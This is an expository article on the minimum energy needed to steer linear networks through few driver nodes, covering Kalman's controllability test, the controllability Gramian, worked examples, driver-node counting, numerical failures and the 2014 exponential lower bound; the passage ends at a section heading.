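# Exponential growth of minimum control energy in networks steered through few driver nodes

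## What it means to steer a network, and how the cost is measured

Minimum control energy is the least total effort with which outside inputs can bring a network from one state to another in a given time. It measures how hard a network is to control, whereas the older notion of controllability covers only whether control is possible. In a large network, inputs at a few nodes may be enough to reach every state in principle, but the energy needed to reach some of those states can grow exponentially with the number of nodes. The mathematics goes back to work on optimal control around 1960 by the engineer Rudolf Kalman and others. From 2011 on, physicists and engineers applied it to power grids, cells and social networks.

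### The linear model

The usual model treats a network as n nodes, each with a number, its state, that changes under the influence of the other nodes. In a power grid a node may be a generator, and its state the amount by which the generator runs faster or slower than normal. Among people, a state may be the distance between someone's present opinion and the view that person would drift back to if nobody argued. With x for the column of all n states, the model is

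dx/dt = Ax + Bu.

The entry in row i and column j of the state matrix A is the strength with which node j acts on node i, or zero if there is no link. The diagonal entries set how fast each node returns to rest on its own. The column vector u holds the inputs that someone outside the network chooses over time, and the input matrix B determines which nodes receive them. A node that receives an outside input directly is a driver node (some papers write "control node" or "input node"). If there are m driver nodes, each with its own input, B has m columns, each with a single 1 in the row of its driver node and zeros elsewhere.

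A network is stable if its state decays to rest without input, which happens when every eigenvalue of A has a negative real part. A is symmetric if every link is equally strong in both directions; symmetric networks are the simplest members of a wider class, the normal networks. Few real networks are linear, but a linear model often tracks a nonlinear system well near a resting point. In *Control Principles of Complex Networks*, a review of the field, Liu and Barabási (2016) treat the linear case as the one to understand first. They also say that linear models accurately describe how agreement forms among many agents.

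Sometimes it is more natural to let time run in steps, as when a pollster asks for opinions once a week. The model is then

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t),

and stability means that every eigenvalue of A is smaller than 1 in absolute value. Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo (2013), in *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks*, work with this version. The formulas for the two versions match almost line by line, with sums in place of integrals.

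### Kalman's condition

A network is controllable, in Kalman's sense, if some input takes it from any state to any other in finite time, at whatever cost. The stepwise model shows most easily when this holds. Start from rest and apply inputs for T steps. The state at the end is

x(T) = Bu(T−1) + ABu(T−2) + … + Aᵀ⁻¹Bu(0),

where the last power is T−1. Inputs at the final step have had time to reach only the driver nodes, inputs one step earlier have also passed through the links once, and so on. So the reachable states are exactly the combinations of the columns of B, AB, A²B and their successors. A theorem of linear algebra, due to Cayley and Hamilton, guarantees that the n-th and higher powers of A add nothing new. The network is therefore controllable if and only if

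rank [B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] = n,

and the same condition holds in continuous time.

Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, stated the criterion and left the proofs to a companion paper with Ho and Narendra. Kalman (1968), in *Lectures on Controllability and Observability*, called the criterion the "basic lemma" and dated his own definition of controllability to the first part of 1959. He wrote that the Soviet mathematician Gamkrelidze had used an equivalent condition for a single input in 1957, but only as a technical requirement in minimum-time control problems.

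Lall's Stanford lecture notes, *Controllability and state transfer*, give a small network that fails the test. At each step, two nodes swap states and both receive the same input. The columns B and AB are identical, so the rank is 1 instead of 2. If the nodes start in the same state, no input can make them differ. For example, two people who adopt each other's view every week and hear the same broadcast would stay in agreement if they started that way, whatever was broadcast.

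The rank condition does not account for the size of the input. According to Lall's notes, a controllable network in continuous time can reach any state arbitrarily quickly if the input is large enough, but real controllers have limited inputs. The matrix in the condition also contains powers up to Aⁿ⁻¹, whose entries become extremely large or small when n is large, and Liu and Barabási warn that rounding errors then make the computed rank unreliable. Finally, the test requires the link weights, which are often unknown. Researchers usually get around this by using structural controllability, which requires only the pattern of links.

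### The input that costs least

Control energy puts a number on the size of the input. It is the integral of the squared inputs over time,

E = ∫ (u₁² + … + uₘ²) dt from 0 to T,

or the corresponding sum in the stepwise model. Energy here stands for effort and need not be physical. Because of the square, twice the input for the same time costs four times as much, and a short burst costs more than a long gentle push with the same total.

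Many inputs lead from rest to a given final state x_f at time T. Finding the cheapest is a problem in least squares. In the stepwise model, stack all the inputs, latest first, into one long column U, and write C for the matrix [B, AB, …] with one block for each of the T steps. The requirement is CU = x_f. With a prime for the transpose, consider the candidate

U* = C′(CC′)⁻¹x_f.

The input U* = C′(CC′)⁻¹x_f reaches the target because CU* = x_f. Any other input that reaches the target has the form U* + V with CV = 0. Then V is perpendicular to U*, because V′U* = (CV)′(CC′)⁻¹x_f = 0. By Pythagoras, the energy of U* + V is the energy of U* plus the energy of V, so no input that reaches the target uses less energy than U*. Lall gives the formula, and a lecture by Peet proves the continuous version with the same orthogonality argument.

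The matrix CC′ is the controllability Gramian, W. In continuous time it is

W = ∫ e^(At) BB′ e^(A′t) dt from 0 to T,

where e^(At) is the matrix that carries a state forward by a time t when no input acts. Each column of e^(At)B is what remains in the network, a time t after a sharp unit pulse at one driver node. The Gramian adds up these remains over the whole period, so it is large in the directions in which pulses leave a strong trace. The cheapest input and its cost are

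u*(t) = B′ e^(A′(T−t)) W⁻¹x_f,

E = x_f′W⁻¹x_f.

Baggio (2023), in *Control Energy Exponents in Large-Scale Networks*, credits this energy formula to Kalman, Ho and Narendra (1963). W is invertible exactly when the network is controllable, so it can be used both to test for controllability, as Kalman's criterion does, and to calculate the minimum energy. *Controllability scores of linear time-varying network systems* (2025) describes how the formula keeps its form when A and B change over time. *Minimum-Energy Control For Control-Affine Systems* (2026) attempts a similar construction for a class of nonlinear systems.

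A longer control period can only add to the Gramian W, so it never raises the minimum energy. In a stable network, this energy levels off as the period grows, and reaching any state other than rest takes some energy even with unlimited time. Lall points out, however, that some states of an unstable network can be reached with arbitrarily little energy given enough time, because the instability amplifies a small input.

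The formula assumes that the network starts at rest. From another starting state x₀, the inputs need to supply only the difference between the target and the state the network would reach without them, so x_f − e^(AT)x₀ replaces x_f. *Minimum energy control for complex networks* (2016) splits such a transfer into a return to rest and a departure from rest, and counts the difficult directions of both. If the network is stable and there is no time limit, the return requires no input energy because the old state decays on its own. The quantity x′W⁻¹x is the energy needed to reach a state at time T. It excludes the energy needed to stay there, and with few driver nodes staying may be impossible.

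The states that one unit of energy can reach from rest are those with x′W⁻¹x ≤ 1, and they fill an ellipsoid around the resting point. Stanford University's *Controllability and Observability* (2001), another set of lecture slides, proves that the ellipsoid's axes lie along the eigenvectors of W and that each half-axis is as long as the square root of its eigenvalue. One unit of energy therefore moves the network far along a long axis but hardly at all along a short one. Because the energy needed rises with the square of distance, reaching a state at distance 1 along an axis takes energy equal to one divided by that axis's eigenvalue. *From Controllability to Information* (2025) makes the same point by using W⁻¹ to measure distance, so that states that are hard to reach count as far away even if they look near.

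### Two nodes, worked by hand

Take two colleagues whose opinions each fall back to rest at rate 2 and pull on each other with strength 1. A campaigner can speak only to the first:

dx₁/dt = −2x₁ + x₂ + u

dx₂/dt = x₁ − 2x₂

The column B is (1, 0) and AB is (−2, 1). Neither is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2 and the network is controllable from node 1.

For a stable network with unlimited time there is no need to do the integral. Lall shows that W then solves the Lyapunov equation, AW + WA′ + BB′ = 0, which is linear in the entries of W. Call the diagonal entries a and c and the off-diagonal entry b. The equation becomes

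−4a + 2b + 1 = 0,  a − 4b + c = 0,  2b − 4c = 0,

with the solution a = 7/24, b = 2/24, c = 1/24. Inverting W gives the cost of any state:

E = 8x₁² − 32x₁x₂ + 56x₂².

With inputs at both nodes, the same steps give E = 4x₁² − 4x₁x₂ + 4x₂². The table compares the two cases for states at distance 1 from rest.

| Final state (x₁, x₂) | Energy, input at node 1 only | Energy, inputs at both nodes |
|---|---|---|
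| Node 1 alone (1, 0) | 8 | 4 |
| Node 2 alone (0, 1) | 56 | 4 |
| Both together (0.71, 0.71) | 16 | 2 |
| Opposite directions (0.71, −0.71) | 48 | 6 |
| Easiest from node 1 (0.96, 0.29) | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Hardest from node 1 (0.29, −0.96) | 60.8 | 5.1 |

The second input reduces the energy needed to reach the easiest state by only a tenth, but it cuts the energy for the hardest state by a factor of about twelve.

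Moving the second colleague alone takes an energy of 56, and much of the effort goes into undoing a side effect on the first. With time s left before the deadline, the minimum-energy input is 20e^(−s) − 36e^(−3s), and the integral of its square is 56. The input is positive for most of the period, as the campaigner wins over the first colleague, who draws the second along. It changes sign about 0.29 time units before the end and finishes at −16, because the campaigner now has to argue the first colleague back to the starting point before the second one's opinion fades. At the deadline, x₂ is already falling at rate 2, and no input at node 1 can stop that without moving node 1 again.

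These energies assume the campaigner has unlimited time. Moving node 2 alone takes an energy of about 94 in one time unit and about 273 in half a unit.

The strength of the link matters even more. If the strength is a number k between 0 and 2 instead of 1, moving node 1 alone still takes an energy of 8, but moving node 2 alone takes 64/k² − 8. That is 6,392 at k = 0.1 and 639,992 at k = 0.01, more than ten thousand times the energy needed at k = 1. Kalman's test doesn't detect this increase, because every one of these networks passes it unless k = 0.

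### Worst, average and best case

A network with many nodes has too many states to list in a table, so researchers summarize W with a single number, and their conclusions depend partly on which number they choose.

The worst-case energy, needed to reach the hardest state at unit distance, is one divided by the smallest eigenvalue of W. The best-case energy, needed to reach the easiest state at that distance, is one divided by the largest eigenvalue. The average over all directions is the trace of W⁻¹ (the sum of its diagonal entries) divided by n. For the two colleagues with one input, the worst case is 60.8, the best 3.2 and the average 32. With inputs at both nodes, these are 6, 2 and 4.

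The volume of the ellipsoid is proportional to the square root of the determinant of W. Adding the second input quadruples the area that can be reached with one unit of energy. Volume can be misleading when the ellipsoid is long and thin, because a few very long axes can make up for several very short ones.

Sources disagree about how the trace of W relates to control energy. *On Submodularity and Controllability in Complex Dynamical Networks* (2014) describes it as inversely related to the average energy, and *Minimum energy control for complex networks* takes a similar view. Baggio sees no direct link. Pasqualetti and colleagues show that the average energy is at least n divided by the trace of W, with no matching upper limit. The example of the two colleagues supports the sceptics. As the strength k of the link between them falls from 1 towards 0, the trace of W falls only from 1/3 towards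 1/4, while the average energy, 32/k², goes to infinity. A large trace indicates that some directions are easy to reach, but others may still be out of reach.

Pasqualetti and colleagues measure control energy by the worst case, because real controllers have limited energy and so cannot bring a network with small Gramian eigenvalues to certain states. This measure is most useful when a controller may have to reach any state. If the controller has a particular goal x_f, the relevant energy is x_f′W⁻¹x_f, and the hardest state to reach may be one that nobody wants. The average energy is the mean of n positive numbers, the largest of which is the worst case, so it is at least the worst case divided by n. Baggio therefore treats the two measures as equivalent up to a factor that grows only polynomially with n, which is minor when the energy itself grows exponentially.

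## How few driver nodes are needed, and why control then failed in practice, 2011 to 2013

### Counting inputs from the wiring alone

In 1974 C.-T. Lin worked out how far one can tell whether a network is controllable from its pattern of links, without knowing their weights. In Lin's setting, each entry of A and B is either fixed at zero, because there is no link, or free to take any value. A network is structurally controllable if it passes Kalman's test for some choice of the free values, in which case it passes for almost every other choice too. In a three-node example from Liu and Barabási, the input enters at node 1, node 1 acts on nodes 2 and 3, and nodes 2 and 3 act on each other. If aᵢⱼ is the strength with which node j acts on node i, this network fails the test only when a₃₂a₂₁² exactly equals a₂₃a₃₁², and even then the slightest change in one of these weights makes the network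 controllable.

By Lin's theorem, a pattern of links can fail to be structurally controllable in only two ways. Either some node can't be reached by a path from any input, or the pattern contains a dilation, a group of nodes that together receive links from fewer nodes than the group contains. The simplest dilation is a star in which one hub acts on two leaves. If the leaves have no dynamics of their own, each just accumulates what the hub sends, so their states keep a fixed ratio that no signal at the hub can change.

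Yang-Yu Liu, Jean-Jacques Slotine and Albert-László Barabási turned this theorem into a count in *Controllability of Complex Networks* (2011). They used a matching, which is a set of links such that no two start at the same node and no two end at the same node. If the largest matching in the network has |M*| links, the smallest number of independent inputs that makes the network structurally controllable is

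m = max(n − |M*|, 1).

A matching consists of separate paths and closed loops. One input at the start of a path controls the whole path. A closed loop can receive its signal from another part of the network that is already controlled, so it needs no input of its own. The network therefore needs one input for each node at which no matching link ends. In a chain of n nodes, all n − 1 links fit into the matching, and one input is enough. In a star with a hub and n − 1 leaves, only one link fits, and the network needs n − 1 inputs.

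Searching through all possible sets of drivers would require running Kalman's test about 2ⁿ times, whereas a standard algorithm finds the largest matching quickly even in big networks. However, the formula counts independent signals, and one signal may have to feed several nodes. In a five-node example from Liu and Barabási, two signals are enough, but they must enter at three nodes.

The main finding of 2011 was that the number of driver nodes depends mostly on how many links the nodes have. In large random networks with directed links, the fraction of nodes that need an input falls roughly as e^(−⟨k⟩/2), where ⟨k⟩ is the average number of links per node, counting both incoming and outgoing. Many real networks are closer to scale-free, with a few hubs that have very many links and a share of nodes with k links that falls as k^(−γ). For these networks, the fraction that need an input falls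 more slowly, as e^(−⟨k⟩/2 · (1 − 1/(γ−1))). At an average of ten links, the formulas give about 0.7% of nodes for the random network, 8% for a scale-free one with γ = 3 and 19% for one with γ = 2.5. As γ approaches 2, nearly every node needs its own input.

Sparse and uneven networks therefore looked the hardest to control. *Why we live in hierarchies* (2017) points out that such networks often evolved to control something else, such as those that switch genes on and off. Driver nodes also tended not to be hubs. If a node has many incoming links, one of them nearly always fits into the matching, so the node seldom needs an input of its own.

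Both conclusions depend on whether the model assigns states to nodes or to links. In *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011), Nepusz and Vicsek assigned them to links, so that a person, for example, can pass different messages to different friends. In their model, gene-regulation networks were particularly easy to control, and hubs with many outgoing links were the preferred drivers.

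### Why one input can be enough

A more basic objection, raised within weeks, concerned the diagonal of A. The 2011 count set each diagonal entry to zero unless the data recorded a link from that node to itself, and most of the data did not. A zero means that a node left alone keeps its state forever. Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011), in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*, argued that few natural systems behave this way, because molecules degrade and a neuron without input returns to its baseline. They added that a network with an all-zero diagonal cannot be stable. The eigenvalues of A have the same sum as its diagonal entries, which is zero in this case, so they cannot all have negative real parts.

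If every node has its own dynamics, each node in effect has a link to itself. These n self-links form a matching because no two share a start or an end. So n − |M*| is zero, and one input is enough regardless of the other links.

Cowan and colleagues also proved this without matchings. Their proof starts with one input connected to every node, all link weights between nodes set to zero, and a different decay rate for each node. Every node then responds to the common signal at its own speed, so the system passes Kalman's test. By Lin's theorem, it also passes for almost all other weights. The input only needs to connect directly to enough nodes that all the others lie downstream of them. If every node can be reached from every other, directly or through other nodes, one driver node is enough.

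The star shows why the two counts differ. Let the hub decay at rate p₁ and the leaves at rates p₂ and p₃, and let the hub act on them with strengths a and b:

dx₁/dt = −p₁x₁ + u

dx₂/dt = −p₂x₂ + ax₁

dx₃/dt = −p₃x₃ + bx₁

The determinant of Kalman's matrix is ab(p₂ − p₃), which is zero when the two leaves decay at the same rate. This includes the 2011 case, in which neither leaf decays. Liu and Barabási state the general rule that giving every node an identical self-link does not change the number of inputs needed, because adding the same number to every diagonal entry of A does not change the rank of Kalman's matrix. The 2011 count therefore applies to networks whose nodes all decay at the same rate, while a single input is enough when the rates are unrelated. Cowan and colleagues accepted the mathematics of the 2011 paper and disputed only its assumption that nodes do not decay.

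They did not recommend steering real networks through one input either, calling that conclusion "neither reasonable nor practical". They argued that almost every system is controllable in Kalman's sense, so engineers should ask whether a system is *almost uncontrollable*, meaning that reaching some states requires excessively large inputs. In practice, engineers treat such states as unreachable.

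The star makes it easy to see how bad this can get. Suppose that a newsletter (the hub) reaches two readers who differ only in how fast they forget. Its editor wants to leave them with opposite views, at (0, 0.71, −0.71), and has unlimited time. With p₁ = 2 − 1 = 1 and a = b = 1, the Gramian gives these energies:

| Decay rates of the two readers | Energy to set them at odds |
|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 3,090 |
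| 2 and 2.1 | about 128,000 |
| 2 and 2.01 | about 11.6 million |
| 2 and 2 | impossible |

Kalman's test distinguishes only the last row from the others, and structural controllability does not distinguish any of them, because all four rows have the same pattern of links. In the first three rows, the editor can steer the readers independently only because they forget at different rates. Once the difference between those rates is small, the energy required grows as its inverse square.

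Cowan and colleagues pointed out another limit on single inputs. A controller can hold only as many independent quantities at chosen levels as it has independent inputs. One input can bring a thousand nodes to a prescribed state for an instant, but it can hold only one quantity at a chosen level.

### First estimates of the energy

In *Controlling complex networks*, Yan, Ren and colleagues (2012) studied how much energy it takes to control a network through a single driver node when links are equally strong in both directions. They considered the least and most energy needed to reach a state at unit distance, which are the best-case and worst-case energies defined earlier. They focused on how these energies depend on the control time T and found two regimes.

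When T is short, the best-case energy is about 1/T in every network. The easiest thing to do in a hurry is to move the driver node itself, and for that the rest of the network hardly matters. When T is long, the outcome depends on whether the network's own dynamics help or resist. For journeys that start from rest, the results are:

| Network without input | Easiest state, long T | Hardest state, long T |
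|---|---|---|
| Every direction decays (stable) | levels off above zero | levels off above zero |
| Some directions grow, others decay | falls towards zero | levels off above zero |
| Every direction grows | falls towards zero | falls towards zero |

The change from one regime to the other comes at a control time of about 1/(2|λ|), where λ is the eigenvalue of the direction that dominates at long times. Allowing more time saves energy up to roughly that point, but in a stable network any further increase saves almost nothing.

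For the best case in a stable network, Yan et al. also give a formula for the level, −1/[(A + A′)⁻¹]_cc, where c is the driver node. The formula replaces the largest eigenvalue of the Gramian with the sum of all its eigenvalues, so it slightly underestimates the level. In the earlier example of two colleagues, it gives 3, while the exact value is 3.2.

They had no such formula for the worst case and computed it numerically. In a scale-free network of 20 nodes with one driver, the worst-case energy at short times fell as about the 36th power of the control time T. Doubling T then halves the energy for the easiest state and divides the energy for the hardest by about 69 billion. Trélat and Zuazua (2026) explain this steep fall in *Two-term small-time spectral expansions for controllability Gramians*. With n nodes and one input, the smallest eigenvalue of W shrinks as T^(2n−1) when T goes to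 zero, so the worst-case energy for 20 nodes grows as T^(−39). The measured exponent of 36 was fitted over short but nonzero times, so some gap from 39 is expected. The exponent was known before 2026, and Trélat and Zuazua add the next term in the expansion.

An exponent that grows with n suggests that, at a fixed short time, the energy grows at least exponentially with network size, but neither paper establishes this. Yan and colleagues did not derive how the worst case depends on n, and Trélat and Zuazua warn that their expansion may break down if n grows while T shrinks.

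Yan and colleagues attributed the high energy to detours. A signal that enters at one node reaches the others only through the network, so even the lowest-energy input takes the state along a roundabout route. They also found that a hub is often a poor choice of driver. It sends much the same signal to many neighbours, so they respond alike, and steering them to different states takes a lot of energy. For the same reason, scale-free networks had a much higher worst-case energy than random networks of equal size. When several nodes received one common signal, adding a well-connected node to the group could drastically raise the worst-case energy. The 2011 finding that drivers tend not to be hubs is consistent with these results but has a different cause.

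### Computed inputs that missed their targets

The formula for the minimum-energy input contains W⁻¹. Sun and Motter (2013), in *Controllability transition and nonlocality in network control*, tried to evaluate it numerically for random networks of 100 or more nodes with an average of ten links each. They drew all weights and diagonal entries at random between −1 and 1, and chose the driver nodes at random. One driver is enough for practically every such network, according to Kalman's test. They then calculated the minimum-energy trajectory between two given states and counted the attempt as a success if it ended within 10⁻⁶ of the target.

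Control always failed with few driver nodes, but the success rate jumped from zero to nearly one when about 20% of the nodes were drivers. The jump was sharper in larger networks and came at a slightly higher fraction. Choosing the best-connected or worst-connected nodes as drivers instead of random ones made almost no difference. In scale-free networks, the jump began at about the same fraction but was more gradual, so networks with the most uneven distribution of connections needed more drivers before control became reliable.

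Neither side of the dispute over counting inputs had predicted a figure like 20%. This figure also varied less than their counts, which range from one node to most of the network, depending on the diagonal entries of the network's matrix. But it depends on the networks tested, the tolerance chosen and the use of ordinary computer arithmetic.

The failure comes from rounding. Let g be the smallest eigenvalue of W divided by the largest. A computer that works with relative precision ε makes an error of order ε/g when it inverts W, and the calculated trajectory misses its target by a similar amount. To land within a distance η, control therefore needs

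g > ε/η, up to a constant that depends on the network and the task.

Ordinary double precision keeps about 16 significant digits, so ε is about 10⁻¹⁶. With η = 10⁻⁶ the threshold is 10⁻¹⁰, and Sun and Motter's simulations agreed with it. A matrix like this has full rank in theory but not full *numerical rank*, because some of its eigenvalues are too small to distinguish from zero at the computer's precision. Sun and Motter proposed full numerical rank of W as the test of whether a network is controllable in practice.

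More digits of precision lower the threshold only in proportion to ε, whereas g falls exponentially as drivers are removed or nodes added. Each extra digit therefore allows for only a roughly fixed number of additional nodes, and Sun and Motter concluded that in large networks any realistic gain in precision would barely shift the 20%. They compared this to weather-like chaos, where better measurements extend a forecast only a little. The exponential fall was a numerical observation in 2013, and a proof that covers the energy followed in 2014.

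### A chain that passes Kalman's test perfectly

Kalman's matrix can have full rank and be well conditioned even when control fails in practice. Sun and Motter showed this with a chain 1 → 2 → … → n in which every link has strength 1, no node has a self-link, and the input enters at node 1. Here B is the first unit vector, AB the second, A²B the third, and so on, so Kalman's matrix is the identity, which has the best possible condition number.

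The Gramian of the same chain is close to singular. A time t after a unit pulse at node 1, node i stands at tⁱ⁻¹/(i−1)!, and over one unit of time these responses give

Wᵢⱼ = 1/[(i + j − 1)(i − 1)!(j − 1)!].

Far down the chain, the responses of neighbouring nodes are tiny and have nearly the same shape, so an input that moves one of them moves the other almost in step. An explicit inverse that Trélat and Zuazua quote for this kind of matrix makes the cost easy to work out. Moving the last node alone by one unit, in one unit of time, takes an energy of (2n−1)!(2n−2)!/((n−1)!)²:

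| Nodes in the chain | Energy to move the last node alone |
|---|---|
| 2 | 12 |
| 3 | 720 |
| 5 | 25 million |
| 10 | 6 × 10²¹ |
| 20 | 7 × 10⁵⁶ |

Extra time lowers the energy, since a control period of T divides these figures by T^(2n−1). With ten units of time, the five-node chain needs an energy of only 0.025, but the 20-node chain still needs about 7 × 10¹⁷.

A small g does not always mean a high energy, because g is also small when the largest eigenvalue is very large, as in a network that amplifies some signals strongly. In the chain, the largest eigenvalue stays below 1.4 over one unit of time, so g is small only because the smallest eigenvalue is small. With the threshold of 10⁻¹⁰, a computer using 16 digits can steer a chain of five nodes but just fails at six. Using 32 digits raises the limit to eleven.

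### Why a nearby target can need a long journey

Sun and Motter also measured the length of the trajectories. They started networks of 100 nodes at a distance of 1 from rest and set targets 0.01 from the starting state. With 15% of the nodes as drivers, the average path to the target was about 10⁵ long, ten million times the straight-line distance. Moving the target closer did not shorten the path.

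They proved that such a detour is unavoidable. The rate of change of a non-driver node k is (Ax)_k, which depends only on the present state of the network and not directly on the input. If (Ax)_k is positive at the start, x_k is rising, so to reach a target where x_k is slightly lower, the controller must first bring the network into a region where (Ax)_k is negative. That region lies a fixed distance from the start, however close the target is.

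Their two-node example is dx₁/dt = x₁ + u, dx₂/dt = x₁, where x₂ behaves like the position of a vehicle and x₁ like its speed. To end up one centimetre further back at the same forward speed, the vehicle has to brake, reverse past that point and accelerate again.

The argument applies to almost every starting state if even one node lacks its own input. The resting state is an exception in most controllable networks. The system does not drift there, so the path to a nearby target stays within a fixed multiple of the target's distance. But Sun and Motter's bound on that multiple contains W⁻¹, so the bound can be enormous when the worst-case energy is enormous.

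With more driver nodes, fewer nodes have to be steered indirectly through the network, so the paths are shorter. Sun and Motter described this as a trade-off: either the inputs are spread widely over the network or the trajectory travels far through its possible states. Long trajectories are a further problem in real systems because a linear model usually holds only near a resting point, and a path of length 10⁵ would leave that neighbourhood long before it reached a target 0.01 away.

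Liu and Barabási qualify the practical lesson by noting that engineers seldom compute a complete input in advance and then apply it, because this approach is very sensitive to noise. Engineers usually measure the state as they go and correct the input, which is more robust. Feedback can correct for rounding errors, but it cannot reduce the energy below the minimum, and it does not remove the detour, because the proof covers every possible input.

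### What researchers do with the tiny eigenvalues

Computers still cannot reliably invert some Gramians of large networks, so researchers commonly set a lower limit on the eigenvalues. In *Persistent Homology Broadens the Controllable Subspace in Human Structural Connectomes*, Sale, Coraggio and colleagues (2026) modelled the brain wiring of 70 people with 68, 114 or 219 regions and mostly one to five driver regions. They added 10⁻⁵ to every eigenvalue of W and raised any that still fell below 10⁻⁵ to that value. The calculated energy to reach any state at unit distance therefore cannot exceed 100,000, however much the model would require without the limit.

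The floor could produce much of the uniformity in one of their findings, that the choice of driver regions hardly affects the average energy. At 219 regions, more than 99.99% of randomly drawn sets of 11 drivers had an average energy within 5% of the lowest in the sample. If most eigenvalues lie below the floor, each of them contributes about 100,000 to the total regardless of which regions receive the input. Sale and colleagues report that the uniformity persists with other floors and with limited control times, which is some evidence that the floor is not the only cause. Still, a lower floor only raises the cap on each eigenvalue's contribution, to 10⁸ for a floor of 10⁻⁸.

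Their comparison of how evenly different driver sets spread control over the possible directions is more reliable, because it depends mainly on the large eigenvalues and its results barely changed as the floor rose from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵.

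## The proof that cost grows exponentially with nodes per driver, 2014

Sun and Motter had seen the exponential fall only in computed examples. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved it for the stepwise model, in a paper that circulated from 2013 and appeared in a journal in 2014, by deriving a lower limit on the worst-case energy. For stable symmetric networks, this limit grows exponentially with n/m, the number of nodes per driver, at a rate that depends on how quickly past inputs fade.

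### A chain in which every link halves the signal

The first example is a chain 1 → 2 → … → n in which node 1 is the driver, every link has weight 1/2, and no node has a self-link. A signal from node 1 therefore halves at each link.

The last input before the deadline is still at node 1 when time runs out. The one before it has reached node 2 at half strength, the one before that has reached node 3 at a quarter, and so on. Each node's final state depends on exactly one input, so W is diagonal, with entries 1, 1/4, 1/16 and so on down to 1/4ⁿ⁻¹. Moving node i alone by one unit takes an energy of 4ⁱ⁻¹, and the worst case is the last node:

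| Nodes in the chain | Worst-case energy, 4ⁿ⁻¹ |
|---|---|
| 5 | 256 |
| 10 | 262,144 |
| 20 | 2.7 × 10¹¹ |
| 50 | 3.2 × 10²⁹ |

Extra time doesn't help. After n steps an input has left the far end of the chain, so earlier inputs contribute nothing.

The chain's length alone does not explain this energy requirement. Olshevsky (2015) points out in *Eigenvalue clustering, control energy, and logarithmic capacity* that if every link has weight 1, all eigenvalues of W equal 1 after n steps. Reaching any state at unit distance then takes an energy of 1, even with a million nodes, because the controller feeds in the desired values in reverse order and each one arrives intact. The continuous-time chain of the previous section also had links of weight 1, but moving the last of its 20 nodes took an energy of 7 × 10⁵⁶ in one unit of time because the signals blurred into one another on the way. Signals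 in the stepwise chain stay separate, so only their fading raises the energy needed.

### Why late inputs are too few and early ones too weak

The proof is easiest to follow for a stable symmetric network. Let λ be the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue of A, so that without input the norm of the state is multiplied by at most λ at every step. Let k = ⌈n/m⌉ − 1, the largest whole number below n/m.

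During the last k steps the controller chooses km numbers, which is fewer than n. The states these late inputs can produce therefore do not fill the n-dimensional space, so some unit vector x is perpendicular to all of them, and the late inputs have no effect along x.

Any movement along x has to come from earlier inputs, and those have already passed through the network at least k times. An input that has passed through τ times keeps at most a fraction λ^τ of its strength. Adding up the squares gives

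x′Wx ≤ λ²ᵏ + λ²ᵏ⁺² + λ²ᵏ⁺⁴ + … = λ²ᵏ/(1 − λ²).

The smallest eigenvalue of W is the lowest value that x′Wx takes over all directions of length 1, so it cannot exceed this sum. The worst-case energy is one divided by that eigenvalue, hence

worst-case energy ≥ (1 − λ²)/λ²ᵏ, with k = ⌈n/m⌉ − 1.

The argument holds for any choice of driver nodes and any number of control steps. If m stays fixed while n grows, and λ stays below some fixed number less than 1, the energy grows at least exponentially with n. Liu and Barabási report the same dependence on nodes per driver, with a maximum energy that scales as e^(n/m).

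The theorem itself covers any network whose matrix A is diagonalizable, meaning that its eigenvectors span the whole space. Let V be the matrix that has these eigenvectors as columns, and cond(V) its condition number, the largest factor by which V stretches any vector divided by the smallest. Choose any threshold μ below 1 that is at least as large as the smallest eigenvalue in absolute value, and let n_μ be the number of eigenvalues no larger than μ in absolute value. Then

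smallest eigenvalue of W ≤ cond(V)² · μ^(2(⌈n_μ/m⌉ − 1))/(1 − μ²).

The proof rewrites the state in terms of the eigenvectors, keeps only the n_μ fast-fading directions, and applies the same counting argument to them. The change of coordinates introduces the factor cond(V)², which equals 1 when the eigenvectors are perpendicular, as in every normal network, and grows without limit as two of them approach the same direction.

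Because the remaining eigenvalues may have any size, the theorem also applies to networks that are not stable. Suppose that people sit in a ring and every week adopt the average of their own view and those of their two neighbours. A view that everyone shares never fades, so one eigenvalue is exactly 1 and the simpler bound fails. But about half the eigenvalues are no larger than 1/3. With μ = 1/3, Pasqualetti and colleagues find that the number of drivers must be at least

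m ≥ (n − 1) · log 3/(log E + log(81/8)),

where E is the highest worst-case energy the controller can afford. For E equal to a million, at least 6.8% of the people in a large ring must be drivers.

They repeat the calculation for a line whose link weights alternate between strong and weak, which makes A asymmetric. Its eigenvectors can be chosen with cond(V) = 2, and the required share falls only to 6.3%. The general lesson, from a lecture on the theorem by Pasqualetti and colleagues, is that a network stays hard to control as it grows if cond(V) stays bounded and a fixed share of the eigenvalues lies below μ. Symmetric lines meet the second condition, and so do large symmetric matrices with random entries, because their eigenvalues settle into a fixed distribution as n increases.

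The theorem's bound also applies to estimating the initial state of all n nodes from measurements at m of them. It limits the signal that the hardest initial state to detect produces at the measured nodes. In a symmetric network with λ = 0.9 and 100 nodes per sensor, some initial state of unit length produces readings whose squares add up to less than 5 × 10⁻⁹ over all time.

### What the bound requires in numbers

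In a stable symmetric network with λ = 0.9, the slowest pattern loses a tenth of its strength per step. With 100 nodes per driver, k is 99 and the worst-case energy is at least 0.19/0.9¹⁹⁸, or about 2.2 × 10⁸. With ten nodes per driver, it is at least 0.19/0.9¹⁸, or about 1.27. The ten-node bound is hardly a constraint, since the worst case is at most 1 when the controller drives every node directly in a single step.

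Solving the inequality for m gives the number of drivers needed to stay within an energy limit. To keep the worst-case energy under a million, at least 1.34% of the nodes must be drivers. This share is the same for networks of any size, so 10,000 nodes require 135 drivers and a million require about 13,400. Kalman's test, by contrast, is usually satisfied with one driver at either size. Raising the energy limit reduces the required share only slowly, because the share depends on the limit's logarithm. Raising it from 10⁶ to 10¹² lowers the share from 1.34% to 0.71%.

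These numbers of drivers are necessary but may be far from sufficient. Pasqualetti and colleagues compared the bound with the best possible choice of drivers in a ring of 20 nodes, and noted that the bound becomes looser as the signals fade more slowly. Results from numerical analysis, some more than a decade older, show how loose the bound is.

### The same decay in older work on Lyapunov equations

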